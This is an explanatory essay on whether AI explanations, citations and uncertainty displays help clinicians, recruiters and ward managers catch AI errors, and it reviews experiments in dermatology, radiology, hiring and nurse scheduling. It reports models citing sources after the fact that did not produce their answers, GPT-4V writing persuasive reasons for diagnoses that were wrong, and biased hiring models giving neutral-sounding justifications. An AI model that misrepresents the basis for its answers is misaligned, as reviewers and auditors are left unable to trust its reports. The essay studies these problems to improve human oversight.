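Most of Claude Opus 5's claims had a basis in the guidelines, but the model quoted too little of them. For example, if it writes that a patient should aim for a blood pressure below 130/80 and return in a month, but quotes only the blood pressure target, the doctor has to open the guideline to check whether it also recommends the one-month follow-up.

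Software can confirm that a quotation is genuine without an LLM, so a hospital can reasonably expect a vendor to do this before showing an answer. Judging whether a source supports a claim takes more thought. *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education*, a guide from September 2026, advises clinicians to read the original passage rather than the model's paraphrase. It distinguishes claims that the source supports directly from those that need a qualification or go beyond the source.

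### Sources that did not lead to the answer

An LLM may answer from its training and then cite whichever passage looks closest to the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) gives an example from a small open model. Asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added a four-word phrase from its answer to a passage about a Batman cartoon episode and repeated the question. The model still named Ledger but now cited the cartoon passage.

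This happened for 9% to 15% of the claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. The model had only 7 billion parameters, so the rates for large commercial models may be quite different. Further training that rewarded correct answers did not make the citations more faithful.

A model may produce an answer first and then look for a passage to cite in support. A doctor can still use the passage to check whether a sentence is true, because whether the passage supports the sentence doesn't depend on how the model came to cite it. But an auditor could mistake the citation for a record of what the system relied on. The citation can also mislead the doctor about the balance of evidence, because a model that looks only for support may leave out a guideline that disagrees.

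### Links to the patient's record

When an LLM summarises a patient's record, the most useful source is usually the entry that each statement is based on. If the summary includes a fall in blood pressure from 118 to 92, the doctor can follow a link straight to the two readings.

The link can still mislead her if the readings come from an earlier admission. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI reports on hospital records, therefore counts a claim as supported only if the cited entry belongs to the right patient and hospital stay and fits the timing. It separately measures whether the report includes the evidence the case required, which might be spread over three to nine tables of the record. A report that omits the patient's penicillin allergy can do badly on this second measure even if every claim it makes is correct and supported.

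Reviewers can't find an omission by following links, because the output has no sentence about the missing information to link from. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a study of AI answers about patients with a blood cancer, used a display that partly addresses this. Reviewers could open each cited report with the relevant passage highlighted, and could see a separate list of documents that the system had retrieved but not cited. If the support was inadequate, they recorded whether the system had overlooked a document it had retrieved, failed to retrieve one, or needed information that wasn't in the record. A doctor could use such a list to spot a report that the system retrieved but ignored, but not one that its search missed.

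### Evidence and trust

People often don't open the sources they are given. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links. In the paper's own experiment, reprinted in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the evidence opened beside the AI's verdict. Of the 208 participants, who were crowdworkers and not clinicians, 64% opened both evidence documents for all eight factual claims they judged. For each claim, they could use the AI's verdict or call for more research.

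Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Written explanations made no clear difference to these rates, but participants who got them checked less. Of those who saw only a verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also got written explanations. Because assignment to these groups was random, the explanations probably caused the difference.

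Participants who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less (−0.29). Both correlations are weak and don't show causation. The researchers measured trust only at the end, so distrust may have led people to check the evidence, or they may have found mistakes in checking it and then trusted the system less. A related result also looks like an error. Trust correlated positively with following the AI's advice across all participants but negatively within each of the three groups, even though the groups barely differed in trust or in how often they followed advice.

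### Calibration

No source can confirm the 40% on the sepsis screen, because it is a prediction about one patient. The doctor can only ask how such predictions have turned out before. Ko (2026) makes a similar distinction, emphasising traceable sources for AI that generates text and calibration for AI that predicts.

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. To check this, a hospital groups past patients by the risk the model predicted and counts how many in each group had sepsis. The numbers below are invented.

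| Risk shown | Patients | Patients with sepsis | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 20% | 300 | 54 | 18% |
| 40% | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| 70% | 50 | 26 | 52% |

This model is accurate at low risks but overestimates high ones, so the doctor should read 40% as roughly 25%. But that 25% is an average over everyone who scored 40%. If 20 of those 100 patients had just had surgery and only two of those 20 had sepsis, the rate for patients like hers would be nearer 10%, though 20 patients are too few to be sure.

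A model can be well calibrated without being useful. Of these 1,450 patients, 155 had sepsis, so a model that gave every patient a risk of 10.7% would be perfectly calibrated, but a doctor couldn't use it to decide whom to treat.

The recruiter can't build such a table, because he never learns how the applicants he rejected would have performed. He therefore can't test a 90% confidence figure that his LLM gives for a ranking.

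### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, chosen to contain the right answer at a fixed rate, such as 90%. Suppose a model estimates where a patient's infection started, and the hospital knows the true source for 19 past patients.

For each past patient, the software computes an error score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true source. If the model gave the lungs 70% and the infection was in the lungs, the score is 0.30. The software sorts the 19 scores and takes the 18th smallest as its cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.80, the software lists every source for a new patient with an error score of 0.80 or less, which means a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives the lungs 55%, the urinary tract 25%, the surgical wound 15% and everything else 5%, the doctor sees "lungs or urinary tract".

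If the new patient resembles the past ones, the score of his true answer is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking of all 20 scores. The chance that it falls in the lowest 18 places is 18/20, so setting the cut-off at the 18th score gives 90% coverage. For n past cases, the rank of the cut-off is (n + 1) times the desired coverage, rounded up.

The calculation works with any model, though a bad one produces longer sets. But it assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. If the 19 patients came from a general medical ward, the guarantee doesn't hold on a surgical ward, where wound infections are more common.

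The guarantee is also an average over cases. A system that covers 95% of ordinary patients and 70% of those who have just had surgery still reaches 90% overall if one patient in five has had surgery. The 90% also does not apply separately to sets with a single answer, which a reviewer may be most inclined to trust. With only 19 past cases, there is about an 8% chance that the cut-off will cover fewer than 80% of future patients. A hospital can reduce that risk by using more cases.

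### Waiting for the model to admit ignorance

A reviewer may hope that an LLM will decline a question it can't answer correctly. The firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models do this with a test of factual recall. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on subjects that include health and law. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and declined questions.

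The lowest rate Artificial Analysis lists is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. The most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly but is not among the three with the lowest rates.

Suppose two models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. If the first gives wrong answers to 60% of the remaining 300 questions, it makes 180 errors. If the second gives wrong answers to 4% of them, it makes 12. A reviewer who checks an answer only when the model expresses doubt could accept all 180 of the first model's errors.

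A model can have a low rate and still know little. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next lowest rate at 8%, which it can achieve by declining to answer most of the questions it doesn't know the answer to. The test measures recall, so a tool that searches for sources or reads a record may behave differently.

The recruiter can test his own system by asking for a detail that a CV doesn't include, such as the date of an applicant's payroll certificate. If the LLM supplies a date, he can't assume that it has the facts for its other answers just because it doesn't report that anything is missing.

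## Do explanations help clinicians tell right advice from wrong?

Suppose the doctor with the sepsis patient would judge 70 of 100 such cases correctly by herself, and the AI judges 80 correctly. If the explanations persuade her to accept all of the AI's advice, her score rises to 80, and in a study that reports only average accuracy, the explanations will appear to have added 10 points. But she now catches none of the AI's 20 errors, even though the hospital asked her to catch them.

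An experiment can show whether explanations help clinicians tell right advice from wrong only if it reports separately how they do when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Many don't. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a study that included only correct advice, as its researchers acknowledge, so a clinician who agreed with everything would have had a perfect score. Among the medical imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 34 measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' decisions, and 23 of those found an improvement. Only six measured safety. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, and the other two found a mixed effect or none. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 review of 20 studies, found none that tested whether explanations changed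 a clinical decision.

### Deliberately biased models

Jabbour and colleagues published one of the best-known trials to report results separately for right and wrong advice in JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Everyone saw some predictions from an ordinary model and some from a deliberately biased one. About half also saw heat maps explaining the predictions.

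Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. The heat maps therefore recovered about two points of the loss, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. The heat maps may have protected clinicians modestly, but those who saw them with the biased model still did much worse than they had without AI.

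The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heat maps marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood this warning could have discounted the prediction, but accuracy did not recover. The models are now several years old, and the trial tested only visual explanations.

### Four displays for lay people

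Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested newer explanations on lay people and physicians. In the lay part, 623 people without medical training, who had little knowledge to check the explanations against, judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI classified 10 of the 12 correctly. Everyone saw its prediction and its confidence, and three of the four groups also saw a heat map, similar cases or a paragraph of reasons written by an LLM.

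The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from people's unaided answers.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With LLM reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, lists the published effects of LLM reasons as a gain of about 13 and a loss of about 21, which match the preprint.

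Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. An explanation that helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones would have increased the gain without increasing the loss, but none of the three explanations did this. They seem to have made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

The losses are larger than the gains partly because only people who disagree with the AI can switch to its answer. Participants were right about 70% of the time without the AI, so most of them already agreed with it when it was right. More of them disagreed with it when it was wrong, so more could switch from a correct answer to a wrong one.

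The LLM reasons may have been especially persuasive because of how the researchers produced them. A separate image model made each diagnosis, and the researchers then asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to explain the diagnosis, even when it was wrong. GPT-4V had no access to the image model's calculation, so it could only produce arguments for the diagnosis. In one case, the image model misclassified an irregular but harmless mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". That description may well have been accurate, but an asymmetrical mole can be harmless.

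Three dermatologists rated the quality of all the explanations. When the AI was right, low-quality LLM reasons helped lay people more than low-quality heat maps or similar cases did, which again suggests that people were responding to the prose rather than its content. Zewe adds in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (MIT News) that non-experts found the explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

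### A break-even calculation

Whether LLM reasons improve average accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right in a share p of cases, the average effect of showing its prediction with LLM reasons is:

13.4p − 21.1(1 − p)

At the study's accuracy of 10 in 12 (83.3%), this gives a gain of about 7.6 points, which matches the reported 7.7 apart from rounding. The same calculation for the prediction alone gives a gain of 4.7 points.

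Lay people do 4.8 points better with LLM reasons than with the prediction alone when the AI is right, and 6.5 points worse when it is wrong. The gain and loss balance when the AI is right about 57.5% of the time (4.8p = 6.5(1 − p), where p is the AI's accuracy). Below that accuracy, lay people would do better with the prediction alone.

By then, however, they would do better still with no AI. Showing LLM reasons stops helping on average when the AI's accuracy falls to about 61%, and showing the prediction alone stops helping at about 63%. So wherever this AI is accurate enough to be worth showing to lay people, adding LLM reasons also improves their average accuracy.

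Whether to leave out the reasons therefore depends on how harmful the extra errors are. If someone correctly suspects a melanoma but dismisses it because of the AI, the harm may be far greater than the benefit of correctly reassuring someone else about a mole. At the study's accuracy, showing the prediction alone is better if each error the reasons cause matters more than about 3.7 errors they prevent.

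These thresholds are all rough. The researchers' adjusted estimate of the extra loss from LLM reasons is 4.8 points, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 9.3, so the true break-even could be well above or below 57.5%. The calculation also assumes that the effects stay constant as accuracy changes. Each participant saw only two wrong predictions, and people who kept seeing them might stop following the AI, which would reduce the loss per error.

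### Primary care physicians

The second part of Xu and colleagues' study involved 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years in practice. They saw photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI, a different one from the lay study, was right in about 79% of cases.

Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with LLM reasons, the smallest gain of the four displays. Zewe writes that clinicians did best with only the prediction. This is true of the averages, but the 8.1-point difference between the prediction alone and LLM reasons could easily be due to chance. Its plausible range runs from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4.4 points in favour of the reasons.

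Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise. They think physicians used the explanation to test a diagnosis they already had in mind, while lay people used it to form one. This is plausible, but the figures can't establish it, because the physicians' accuracy had little room to fall from 11.5%. A physician who switched from her own wrong diagnosis to a different wrong one from the AI would have followed bad advice without lowering her score.

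The study's measure of deference has a similar weakness. It counts participants as deferential if they were wrong whenever the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI entirely but had an 11.5% chance of getting each case right would miss two such cases 78% of the time and be counted as deferential. A lay participant who ignored the AI would miss both only 9% of the time. The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who were counted as deferential more often than the physicians. Experience may have protected the physicians, but students who know less dermatology would also miss more of these cases even without deferring to the AI.

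The physicians also left much of the AI's right advice unused. With its help, their top-ranked diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, although the AI was right in about 79% of cases. They often ranked the right condition second or third, so it appeared in their list about 60% of the time. Their resistance to wrong advice may therefore reflect a general reluctance to put the AI's answer first.

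LLM reasons had one clear benefit for physicians, which was that their confidence better matched whether they were right. The correlation between the two was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with LLM reasons. When the AI was wrong, LLM reasons still improved the match, whereas the other displays made it worse. A better match is useful because doctors who know they are unsure can order a biopsy or ask a dermatologist.

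### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Explanations did better in another large experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short written history and one or two CT or MRI images. One group had no AI. The others saw advice from a 2024 version of GPT-4 as a short answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

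Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasons scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a short answer. The short answer alone gave no clear benefit over no AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help physicians identify and correct the AI's errors.

Their figures on how often radiologists followed the advice do not support that conclusion. Where the table gives a range, the rate depended on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

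| Type of advice | AI right | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |
| Ranked list (first diagnosis) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when GPT-4 gave step-by-step reasons as when it gave a short answer. The group given reasons did better because it accepted more right advice and because the advice it received was right more often. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step had changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations. Errors in the explanations did not deter radiologists from following right diagnoses, which they followed 94% of the time when the explanation contained an error and 91% of the time when it did not.

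The difference in the AI's accuracy amounts to one case in 20. If the two groups' advice was otherwise equally good, this could account for at most 5 of the 7.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasons. But when they kept only the cases in which the AI was equally right or wrong for every group, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasons and 89.6% with the short answer, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. This comparison excludes the cases where advice varied most, so it may miss a real effect.

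The ranked list led to the most over-reliance, even though it follows how doctors are taught to consider alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look complete, so the reader stops thinking of others. A hospital might well choose this format because it seems the most cautious.

### How far the two studies conflict

Xu and colleagues found that physicians gained less with LLM reasons than with a prediction alone, while Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists gained more with them than with a short answer. Both results are consistent with a true benefit of two or three points, because Xu's figures are compatible with anything from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4, and Spitzer's with a gain of 0.3 to 14.2.

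In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis*, dermatologists' balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher when the AI explained its prediction than when it did not. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless lesions.

There may also be real differences between the settings. The radiologists were working in their own specialty, averaged 13.6 years of medical experience, and could check the LLM's steps against a written history. For example, if the LLM listed chronic blindness, an eye mass and liver tumours as signs of a melanoma that had spread from the eye, a radiologist could look up each finding. The primary care physicians had only a photograph, and many of them knew the field less well. The radiologists also saw explanations from the model that had made the diagnosis, while the physicians saw explanations that one model had generated to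 support another model's answer.

The comparison groups differed as well. Physicians in Xu's comparison group saw only a prediction and a confidence figure. The short answers in Spitzer's experiment averaged 63 words and often included a brief rationale, so that experiment partly compared longer reasons with shorter ones.

### Heat maps, formats and a live consultation

Heat maps gave almost no benefit in a Canadian study of 35 neurosurgeons and trainees. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked each participant to decide from 25 brain scans whether the tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade one. Participants were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% after seeing the AI's prediction and 88.5% after also seeing a heat map, while the AI alone was right 88.0% of the time. The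 0.8-point gain from the heat map could easily be chance.

The researchers had compared 16 ways of making the maps and chosen the one that best reflected the model's decisions, so the result is probably not due to an especially unfaithful method. They concluded that the maps gave no clinical reasons that could help a doctor spot a wrong prediction. Participants also rated how well the maps agreed with their own judgment, but these ratings did not reliably indicate whether a prediction was right. They gave the map for one correct prediction 3.1 out of 10 and the map for a wrong one 6.7, though the researchers question the reference diagnosis for the second scan. The study took place in 2021 and 2022, and the AI was wrong on only three of the 25 scans.

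Clinicians may not notice how an explanation affects them. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, simulated AI advice on chest X-rays. One type of explanation pointed to an area of the X-ray, while the other gave more general reasoning and used similar images from earlier examinations (Health Imaging, *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*). The type of explanation affected both the physicians' diagnostic performance and their trust in the AI, even when they were unaware of it. A hospital therefore can't choose a good explanation just by asking its staff which one helped.

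Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, also found that doctors can trust one form of explanation more without being more accurate with it. They showed 22 general practitioners the same kind of AI advice on lung disease with four forms of explanation: a decision tree, a flowchart, a table and highlighted text. Highlighted text earned the most trust and decision trees took the least mental effort, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. There was little room for an effect because the doctors chose between only three diagnoses and were right more than 95% of the time. Everyone saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation was better than none.

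A trial published in September 2026 used a better way to measure over-reliance. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors spoke to patients simulated by an LLM in 260 difficult consultations. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed likely diagnoses with brief reasons. In the others, it still made suggestions, but the doctor couldn't see them.

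The right diagnosis was among the doctors' top three 74.6% of the time when they could see the AI's help and 62.3% of the time when they could not. When the AI was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they could not. Many of the shared errors would therefore have happened anyway, so the estimate of over-reliance is the 17-point difference. The trial had so few doctors and cases that this difference could be due to chance. It did not test suggestions without reasons. At least one author is affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer.

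Intensive-care staff interviewed by Rahman and colleagues expected explanations to matter less once they knew a tool well. These experiments can't test that, because participants typically judged only nine to 40 cases. A doctor who has seen an alarm fail 50 times on patients just back from surgery may no longer need an explanation to doubt the alarm for such patients.

### Should the clinician answer first?

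In some designs, clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning people to one of two orders. In one, participants answered alone, then saw the AI's advice and could revise their answer. In the other, they saw the photograph and the advice together, then reconsidered with the advice hidden.

Final average accuracy was about the same whether or not participants saw the AI first. The difference was 0.5 points among lay people and 2.0 among physicians, neither distinguishable from zero. Seeing the AI first increased the share of deferential participants by 8.4 points among lay people, though this was not significant after adjustment, and by 19.0 points among physicians who saw LLM reasons. The study also reports that both groups did worse on wrong predictions when they saw the AI first.

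Zewe and Columbia DBMI both recommend that clinicians commit to their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In the version Zewe describes, the AI then suggests other conditions to consider, so that it adds to the clinician's thinking instead of replacing it. Columbia DBMI goes further, saying that doctors' ability to catch AI errors "depends on thinking for themselves first". The evidence is weaker than that claim suggests, because the measure of how much people deferred to the AI is unreliable for physicians, and physicians' final accuracy was the same whether they committed before or after seeing the AI's answer.

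There is also evidence for showing advice early. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnoses when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. If an AI suggests Lyme disease at the start of an appointment, the doctor can ask about tick bites and look for a rash elsewhere on the body, but by the time she has settled on eczema, the patient may have left. Xu's study used photographs, so there was no patient to question and this advantage could not appear.

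The better order probably depends on what the AI is for. If a hospital mainly wants it to suggest conditions that doctors overlook, showing the advice first makes sense. If the doctor is there to check the AI, she should answer first so that her judgment is independent of its output. Recording her first answer also lets the hospital count how many AI errors she had avoided by herself, how many she adopted after seeing the advice, and how many of her own errors the AI corrected. The hospital can't separate these if she sees the advice first.

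Requiring clinicians to record their own answer before seeing the AI's takes time, and a busy doctor may type something careless to get past that step. It also doesn't stop clinicians from moving toward the AI's answer. In Jin and colleagues' study, neurosurgeons graded every scan before they saw the AI's prediction, and afterwards they changed their grades only when they had disagreed with it. Their accuracy rose to almost exactly the AI's.

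### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

In these studies, the AI often did better alone than the people judging its advice. Lay people scored 75.8% with an AI that was right 83.3% of the time. In Xu's study, physicians were right about 33% of the time with an AI that was right in about 79% of cases. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

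Reviewers can lower accuracy by overturning right answers as well as raise it by correcting wrong ones. Let a be the share of cases in which the AI is right, u the share of its right answers that the reviewer overturns, and c the share of its wrong answers that she replaces with the right one. The accuracy after review is then:

a(1 − u) + (1 − a)c

Review improves on the AI only if reviewers correct more of its wrong answers than they reject right ones, that is, if (1 − a)c is larger than a × u. In Spitzer and colleagues' step-by-step group, the AI was right in 16 of the 20 cases. The radiologists departed from 6% to 9% of those right answers, losing between 1.0 and 1.5 correct diagnoses. They rejected about 70% of the four wrong answers, or 2.8 of them. To match the AI, they would have had to find the right diagnosis in at least one of those 2.8 cases, and perhaps in more than half. The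 AI was still more accurate than they were, so they evidently fell short of this, rejecting some wrong answers without finding the right diagnosis.

The condition becomes harder to meet as the AI improves. If the AI is right in 95 of 100 cases and the reviewer overturns 2% of its right answers, she loses 1.9 correct answers and has to correct at least 38% of the AI's five errors to make up for them. A persuasive explanation might raise overall accuracy by reducing the number of right answers she overturns, but if it does this by making her agree more often, she will also correct fewer errors.

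A count of right answers doesn't measure everything a reviewer contributes. One missed brain bleed can matter more than several overturned diagnoses of minor conditions, and Spitzer and colleagues did not assess how harmful the errors could be. They also gave the radiologists and the AI the same text and images, whereas a clinician at work usually knows more than the AI does. Xu and colleagues list the lack of patient history and examination among their study's main limitations. Even with only photographs, people tended to do better than the AI when a case was atypical or the image showed something unexpected, while the AI did better when the signs were subtle.

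A skilled clinician can also help by giving the AI better input. In a 2026 study of brain MRI, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much*, 12 doctors gave an LLM their findings and it suggested diagnoses. The LLM was more accurate when it worked from more experienced doctors' findings, but its suggestions improved those doctors' own accuracy less. The experts knew which findings to report, and an explanation of the LLM's answer would not have supplied a finding that a novice had missed.

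Xu and colleagues suggest calling in a second clinician when the AI's advice significantly changes the first one's assessment. This directs human effort to cases where the first clinician and the AI initially disagreed, so at least one of them must have been wrong, but it can't catch errors they share.

The sepsis doctor has the best grounds to override the model's 40% estimate when she has information the model lacks. She may have taken the man's temperature again and found it normal, or he may have told her that he always feels feverish after a general anaesthetic. If she has only the same readings as the model and a feeling that the bar chart looks odd, and the model has a better record than she does on patients like him, overriding it is more likely to introduce an error than correct one.

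## What can staff reviewers do with explanations at work?

Unlike the sepsis doctor, the recruiter gets no test result showing whether he judged an applicant correctly. Even if he hires the applicant ranked 34th, he won't know whether the one ranked 20th would have been better.

Other staff who check AI outputs have similar problems. A ward manager who accepts a suggested shift change finds out whether the shift was short of nurses, but not how the original plan would have worked. A team leader who signs an AI-drafted performance review may help make it come true, because an employee with a poor rating may get duller projects and have less to show the following year. Insurance claims have clearer answers, since the policy's terms often settle whether it covers a treatment, but a claims reviewer may hear of a wrong denial only if the patient appeals. Many of these staff also check far more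 cases a day than a hospital doctor.

The lack of right answers also makes it hard to study whether explanations help. Researchers can't count how many of an AI's mistakes a recruiter catches unless they first decide which applicants were best. Most experiments therefore either measure how closely people follow the AI or use a task with a known answer, such as an exam problem.

### Screening applicants with a biased AI

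Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, measured how closely people follow biased hiring recommendations. Their 528 US participants, recruited online, had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified. Two were White men, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic men. The fifth candidate was unqualified, with a work history in a different occupation. Anyone who avoided that candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got the majority.

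Without AI, or with balanced recommendations, participants favoured White and non-White candidates about equally. They chose a White majority about 90% of the time when the AI recommended only the White candidates for high-status jobs, and about 9% of the time when it recommended only the non-White candidates. When the AI's bias was milder, at levels taken from tests of real models, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them in some conditions, and hiring experience made no detectable difference.

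Following the AI was fairly reasonable here, because participants had little else to help them choose among four equally good candidates, and the AI never recommended the unqualified one. They might have resisted a recommendation for someone clearly worse. But participants picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of the original trials, so some of them were not reading closely. The researchers excluded those trials.

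No single choice in this experiment was a mistake, and the bias appeared only across many scenarios. A recruiter who approves sensible-looking recommendations one at a time can therefore pass the bias on without noticing it. The recommendations came without reasons, so the experiment didn't test whether reasons would have made participants more sceptical. But the neutral-sounding justifications that Karvonen and Marks found in biased hiring models would have given them little to object to.

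### Explanations that nurses liked

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a prototype with 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants and four of them nurses. The software compares a shift plan with forecasts of patients' needs and staff absences, then suggests changes, such as giving a nurse a day off when too many people are on the early shift. Each participant accepted or declined six suggestions with explanations and six without, while wearing glasses that tracked their gaze.

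Each explanation was a short phrase, such as "reduction of overstaffing". The software chooses changes that reduce a penalty for staffing problems and broken rules. The phrases were faithful but incomplete, because each named only the part of the penalty that the change reduced most.

In interviews, 11 of the 16 participants called the explanations meaningful and useful. But on average, participants accepted 4.50 of the six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and rated their confidence at 5.75 out of 7 with explanations and 5.69 without. Questionnaires on trust and ease of use showed no significant difference either. A study this small could have missed a modest effect. It also had no record of which suggestions were good, so a change in acceptance would not have shown whether participants were judging better.

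The explanations did change where people looked. The median share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. A ward manager might notice from the plan that a change leaves two new nurses alone together at night. Rollwagen and colleagues infer that participants partly used the explanations instead of checking the plan. That is plausible, but the seconds spent on the plan did not fall reliably, so its share may have fallen because the explanations added text to read.

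The researchers liken this to the effect of placebic explanations, which raise trust just by being present. "This applicant ranked 34th because 33 others scored higher" is placebic because it has the form of a reason but gives the recruiter nothing new to check. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that even an explanation with random content can make people trust an AI more.

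The nurse study is weak evidence of a placebo effect, because its explanations had real content and trust scores did not rise. A better test would replace the real explanations with empty ones. If reviewers accepted and rejected the same outputs either way, the content of the real explanations would not be helping them. An employer could run this test before paying for an explanation feature.

Rollwagen and colleagues also tested a shaded band around each forecast, which was wider on days when the forecast was less certain. Many participants misread the band, even after reading a note on how to interpret it. When asked for the most or least certain days, they often looked for its highest or lowest point instead of its width. Participants' average confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7 when the band appeared. One participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?"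 Another suggested keeping spare staff available on days when absences were hard to predict.

### Agreement that proves nothing

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high. Three car experts supplied the correct answers. GPT-5.1 gave advice based on each car's photos and specifications together, and the researchers chose listings so that this advice was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw one verdict based only on the photos and another based only on the specifications. Half the participants in each group got written explanations.

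The table shows how often participants made the right decision.

| Advice shown | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 61.8% | 63.9% |
| Combined and separate verdicts | 63.1% | 66.9% |

Explanations therefore added 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points. The gain came from participants following right advice more often, 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. So explanations made people follow the AI more, which raised the score because the AI was usually right, but there was no evidence that explanations helped anyone tell right advice from wrong.

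Every group still did worse than the AI alone. Across the experiment, participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was about twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

More worryingly, when the photos and specifications led to the same verdict, showing the separate verdicts made people follow the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. The share of right advice they followed rose from 70.8% to 80.0%, and the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. But the researchers had set the AI's accuracy at 75% regardless of whether the two verdicts agreed, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. When the verdicts conflicted, showing the conflict changed almost nothing.

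The participants were car buyers, not professional reviewers, but a recruiter could easily make the same mistake. Suppose his software scores an applicant's CV and her written answers separately, and both scores are low. If one LLM produced both scores, it may have made the same error twice, but the recruiter could take them for two assessors reaching the same conclusion.

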